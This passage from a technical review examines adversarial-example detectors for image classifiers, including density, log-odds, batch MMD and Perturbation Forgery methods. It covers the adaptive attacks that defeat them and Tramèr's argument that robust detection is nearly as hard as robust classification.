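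In the original paper's tests, this method caught over 80% of adversarial examples on two of three datasets. It rarely caught any on the third, but the attacker had to make the perturbation 150% larger. The new classifier often labeled an image correctly even when it failed to detect a small perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attack. On MNIST, the outlier class caught 98.5% of adversarial examples built against the original classifier. The new classifier labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the method failed even against an attacker unaware of the defence, since catching 70% of the attacks meant flagging 40% of clean images.

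They then attacked the eleven-label classifier directly, which required no new technique. Their attack already searches for an image on which one chosen label outscores all the others, and the eleventh label adds one more to outscore. The attack succeeded every time. The average distance between an image and its altered version rose about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

Keeping the trained network secret did not help much either. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a substitute network trained on different data, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the defender's network. That was the same share as without the defence, and the changes to the images were only 4% larger. Grosse and colleagues later added a footnote to their paper accepting that optimisation-based attacks defeat the outlier class, though these attacks need more computation.

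Other researchers left the classifier alone and trained a second network as the detector. Carlini and Wagner reduced this case to the previous one. If Zⱼ are the classifier's scores and D is the detector's suspicion score, positive for "adversarial", they gave the combined system an extra label with the score

(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x)

When D is positive, the extra label wins (provided the classifier's top score is positive). An image that gets any other label has therefore fooled the classifier and evaded the detector at once. The table shows how little the detectors raised the average change an attacker needed:

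| Detector | Data | Unaware attacks caught | Change needed without detector | Change needed with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network, on pixels | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second network, on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The inner-layer detector had caught 99% of examples from FGSM and JSMA. On CIFAR-10, the larger changes were still invisible.

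An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the detector's strength, which can make the detector look more robust than it is. Feinman and colleagues proposed running the classifier many times with random units switched off and flagging images on which its answers varied. On CIFAR-10, this detector caught 95% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks when they ignored the detector, and still caught 60% when they used the combined score. The second attack was limited by its loss function, because the measure of variation depended on the classifier's probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, and no single weight could balance it against the size of the perturbation. With a different loss, Carlini and Wagner evaded this detector too.

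### Density in feature space

Feinman and colleagues also proposed the kernel density detector, which is closely related to MMD with a single query. It takes the label t that the classifier gives to an image and measures how close the image's features h(x) are to those of the training images in that class:

density(x) = average over training images s in class t of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

The detector flags images with a low density. It worked on MNIST against an attacker who did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, however, Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density for their wrong class than the original photographs had for their own class.

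The attack on the kernel density detector for MNIST added a penalty to its loss that disappeared once an image's estimated density was higher than that of half of the training images. It started with an ordinary adversarial example and adjusted it until the detector accepted it. This raised the average distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, a size at which people begin to notice the changes. The detector therefore made the attack substantially harder on MNIST but did not stop it. The attacker did not need the defender's data, because a density estimated from a separate 5% of the training images worked equally well.

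Kaya and colleagues tested the density detector on CIFAR-10 against their attack, which matches the features of a whole group of images to those of clean ones. The detector flagged 40% of clean images when its threshold was set to catch 95% of ordinary PGD examples. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of examples from the new attack, it flagged 95% of clean images, which is no better than random guessing.

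### Log-odds under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds Are Odd*, looked at how an image's scores react to random noise. An adversarial perturbation is finely tuned to the network, so noise may disrupt it and let the score of the correct label recover. Suppose the classifier gives image x the label y. For every other label z, the test computes

g(z) = E[Z_z(x + n) − Z_y(x + n)] − [Z_z(x) − Z_y(x)]

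where n is random noise and E is the mean over many draws. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, hence the name "log-odds". The test compares g(z) with its usual range on clean images and flags x if noise helps any other label unusually much. PCD, half of the USAD batch test, relies on a similar instability.

Two groups soon broke the test. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, built adversarial examples whose logits resemble those of clean images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked a clean image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched those of that image. The test assumed that adversarial examples are fragile, and an attacker who knows this can look for ones that aren't.

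### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to expect such failures. He proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Many researchers had turned to detection because they thought it was easier than labelling adversarial examples correctly.

The detector in the proof is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The new classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x, and does the following:

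1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an image x′ that it accepts, and return the label of x′.

The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original image x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. Any image x′ that the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x. Within that distance, the detector never accepts an image that it labels incorrectly, so the label of x′ must be correct.

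So wherever the detector withstands attacks of size ε, the new classifier withstands attacks of size ε/2. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives any point within ε/2 of it a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by ε to x̂ and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label. Then every point within ε/2 of x̂ has that wrong label, including the point halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, where the robust classifier gives the correct label, a contradiction. The detector also rejects every clean image on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on clean images may be much lower than the classifier's.

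### What the reduction leaves open

Nobody could run the new classifier as described, because it would have to search too many images. If ε is 8/255, the search covers changes of up to four brightness levels in either direction. That gives nine possibilities for each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image, or about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient search might find an accepted image quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to. The theorem therefore doesn't produce a practical defence, and it doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. People easily recognise what altered photographs show, so robust classification is presumably possible.

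Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether claims about detectors are plausible. Researchers do not know how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computing time on them. Training on adversarial examples can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but this robustness carries over poorly to new images, and improving it there seems to require more data. The theorem's construction turns a detector into a classifier without using any more data. A detector that far outperforms the best robust classifiers would therefore amount to a breakthrough in classification, and a claim to have built one deserves as much scepticism as a claim to such a breakthrough.

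Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this picture well. One certified classifier was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector achieved 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier achieved 33% (at 8/255) and the detector 32% (at 16/255).

### Checking published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. From each paper he derived a minimum for the detector's accuracy under attack by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, leaving 56%. He then compared the result with the best robust classifier at half the perturbation size. These are some of the comparisons:

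| Detector | Data and perturbation size | Implied accuracy of the detector | Best classifier at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
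| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

All but the last two of the 14 detectors in the table implied a classifier better than any that existed. Tramèr describes these twelve as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of them, but three exceeded it by less than ten percentage points.

Many of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr read their figures as estimates of the worst case. A paper that reports 98% detection of FGSM may be accurate, but the comparison shows that the detection rate is unlikely to hold against every attack of the same size.

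A detector that passes the check can still be insecure. The log-odds test passed easily because its implied accuracy was well below that of existing classifiers, but attackers still broke it.

Tramèr's argument also applies to batches if one treats a whole batch as a single input, although Zhou and colleagues cite his result as a reason to test batches instead of single inputs. Suppose a test accepted a clean batch and flagged every batch within ε of it in which the classifier mislabelled more than a tenth of the images. Given an attacked batch, one could search for a nearby batch that the test accepts, and the classifier would label at least nine tenths of its images correctly. A batch test that withstood every possible attack would therefore imply a robust, though impractically slow, classifier for batches. Averaging over many images helps batch tests against a fixed attack, but the reduction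 gives no reason to think they are secure against an adaptive one.

### Detection followed by denoising

A defender can also keep the batch test without picking out individual images. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) applies an MMD test to each batch of 100 images, using a kernel trained in advance on clean and adversarial examples. If the MMD is below a threshold, the images go straight to the classifier. Otherwise, a denoiser network processes every image in the batch to remove the perturbation before classification. The denoiser is trained to lower the MMD between its output and clean images and to help the classifier label that output correctly.

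On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the full system labelled 67.5% of adversarial examples correctly. The best classifier trained on adversarial examples, with the same network design, managed 63.4%. Most of the credit belongs to the denoiser:

| System | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser on every image | 85.1% | 71.8% |
| MMD test, then denoiser if flagged | 94.2% | 67.5% |

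The MMD test spares clean images the damage that denoising does, which is worth nine percentage points. Under attack it costs four.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why evading the test should weaken an attack. They prove that a classifier's error rate on adversarial examples is at most its error rate on clean images plus twice the total variation distance between the two distributions. An attacker who brings the distributions together must therefore give up some success. This bound is essentially a rearrangement of the lower bound from misclassification. It doesn't protect the MMD test, because Kaya and colleagues' attack almost eliminated the MMD while the total variation distance stayed large.

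The evaluation against adaptive attackers has a more basic problem. The algorithm printed in the paper changes the images in the direction that increases

MMD² + 0.01 · (classifier's loss)

An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would subtract the first term. As printed, the attack mostly makes the batch easier to detect. If the experiment used the printed form, the 67.5% is weak evidence of how the test performs against an attacker who tries to evade it.

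On ImageNet, raising the threshold from 0.025 to 0.030 reduced the accuracy on adversarial examples from 53.75% to 0.46%. Almost all the adversarial batches must have scored between those two values, and the classifier got nearly every example wrong once they passed, so evasion would matter a great deal. The chosen threshold was 0.020, so an attacker would need to lower the statistic by only about a third. The margin was wider on CIFAR-10, where doubling the chosen threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 made little difference. Zhang and colleagues do not report trying Kaya's attack, which had reduced MMD² to less than a twentieth of its usual value for a similar kernel.

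An attacker could also dilute the batch with clean images. When ten of 100 images were adversarial, the system labelled 91.2% of the batch correctly. Even if it did as well as usual on the 90 clean images, it must have labelled about 65% of the adversarial ones correctly. Zhang and colleagues explain that the test tends to pass such batches as clean, in which case the classifier receives the adversarial examples without denoising. An undefended classifier normally labels almost none of these correctly. It did better here probably because the attack had optimised the images to survive the denoiser, which was never applied to them. An attacker who expected the batch to pass would target the classifier alone and might fool it on all ten.

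### Expected perturbation scores

*Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Shuhai Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies MMD to single images by extracting more information from each one. The detector uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to estimate the "score" of an image, the direction in which a small change would most increase the image's probability. It adds noise to the image at many levels, computes the score each time and averages the results. It then measures the MMD between this average and the corresponding averages for a set of clean images.

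The method does not depend on a particular classifier because the diffusion model learns from natural images, but it is slow. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took 397 seconds on 100 ImageNet photographs, compared with about five seconds for the paper's own detector.

The detector identified ordinary gradient attacks almost perfectly but failed on adversarial examples built with generative models. Against Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model to keep its images realistic, the area under the ROC curve was 0.15, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. This may be because images made with one diffusion model score as natural under another. Reversing the detector's verdict would raise the area to 0.85 against this attack, but the detector would then fail on the attacks it now catches.

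Zhou and colleagues also describe the method as vulnerable to adaptive attacks based on diffusion models. Feng Liu co-wrote both their paper and the original one, so this assessment comes partly from someone who worked on the method.

### Perturbation Forgery

Wang and colleagues drop MMD but keep the idea that adversarial perturbations have a recognisable distribution. Their method, Perturbation Forgery, trains a detector on imitation attacks:

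1. Run FGSM on 1,000 images, and fit a normal distribution to the resulting perturbations.
2. For each batch of training images, shift the mean and covariance of this distribution by random amounts.
3. Draw perturbations from the shifted distribution, and keep them only in small, detailed areas of the image that matter most to its content.
4. Add them to half of the images, and train a network to tell this half from the rest.

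The third step imitates attacks that use generative models, which concentrate their changes in such areas. Without the filter that selects fine detail, the area under the curve against Diff-PGD fell from 0.92 to 0.55.

Wang's team compared their detector with the expected perturbation score on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. None of these attacks targeted the detector:

| Attack | Type | Expected perturbation score | Perturbation Forgery |
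|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Gradient | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| AutoAttack | Mostly gradient | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| CDA | Generative network | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| M3D | Generative network | 0.727 | 0.936 |
| Diff-Attack | Diffusion model | 0.470 | 0.922 |
| Diff-PGD | Diffusion model | 0.151 | 0.922 |

The theoretical argument for the method is that the perturbations of all attacks within the same budget have similar distributions, so enough random shifts of one distribution will cover the others. The argument treats perturbations as random noise independent of the image, but an adaptive attacker computes the perturbation from both the image and the detector, and can choose one that would be extremely rare among the training examples.

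Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the detector. On CIFAR-10, they used five attacks that tried to raise the classifier's loss and the detector's loss together, and the average area under the curve was 0.909. If the suspicion scores of clean and adversarial inputs are normally distributed with equal spread, this means catching only about a third of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. They also fixed the balance between the two losses at one value. Results can depend heavily on that choice, as Carlini and Wagner found with the dropout detector.

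### One attack on both kinds of detector

Zhou and colleagues also tried Perturbation Forgery on CIFAR-10 against the 200-step adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack that they used on PCD and USAD. Only the detector's part of the loss changed from one detector to another:

| Detector | What it judges | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation Forgery | One image | 0.0% |
| PCD | Batches of 50 | 41.5% |
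| USAD | Batches of 50 | 44.8% |

The first row differs sharply from the area of 0.909 that Wang and colleagues reported. The longer search probably explains part of the difference, since Wang's standard setting for iterative attacks was ten steps. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the images fooled the classifier or the false positive rate at which they ran Perturbation Forgery, so the threshold may also have been stricter.

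The gap between 0.0% and 44.8% also exaggerates how much better USAD's measurements are, because 0.0% is a rate per image and 44.8% is a rate per batch. If a suspicion score is normally distributed and its average over 50 adversarial images exceeds the 5% threshold 44.8% of the time, the same score would flag a single adversarial image only about 8% of the time. The batch result is therefore compatible with very weak evidence about each image.

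Zhou and colleagues suggest using a batch test to flag suspicious batches and a single-input detector to find the adversarial examples in them. That could work against an attacker who doesn't know about the detectors, but the single-input detector would have found none of the adversarial examples from this attack.

### When attacks are rare

Even a detector that withstood adaptive attacks would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector flags 90% of adversarial inputs and 1% of clean ones. In a million inputs, it would flag 90 of the 100 adversarial inputs and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged inputs would be adversarial.

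For half of the flagged inputs to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% while the detection rate stayed the same. The best of the four single-input detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested against ordinary PGD flagged 34% of clean images when set to catch 95% of attacks. If attacks were just as rare, about one in 3,600 flagged inputs would be an attack.

A batch test could narrow the search for adversarial inputs. If half the images in a flagged batch are adversarial, about 99% of those flagged by the single-input detector with 90% detection and 1% false positives would be adversarial. But this requires the attacker, who controls the spacing, to send many adversarial examples close together. If the same 100 adversarial examples are spread evenly over a million inputs, a batch of 50 almost never contains more than one, and USAD flagged batches with a single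 PGD example no more often than the false positive rate set by its significance level.
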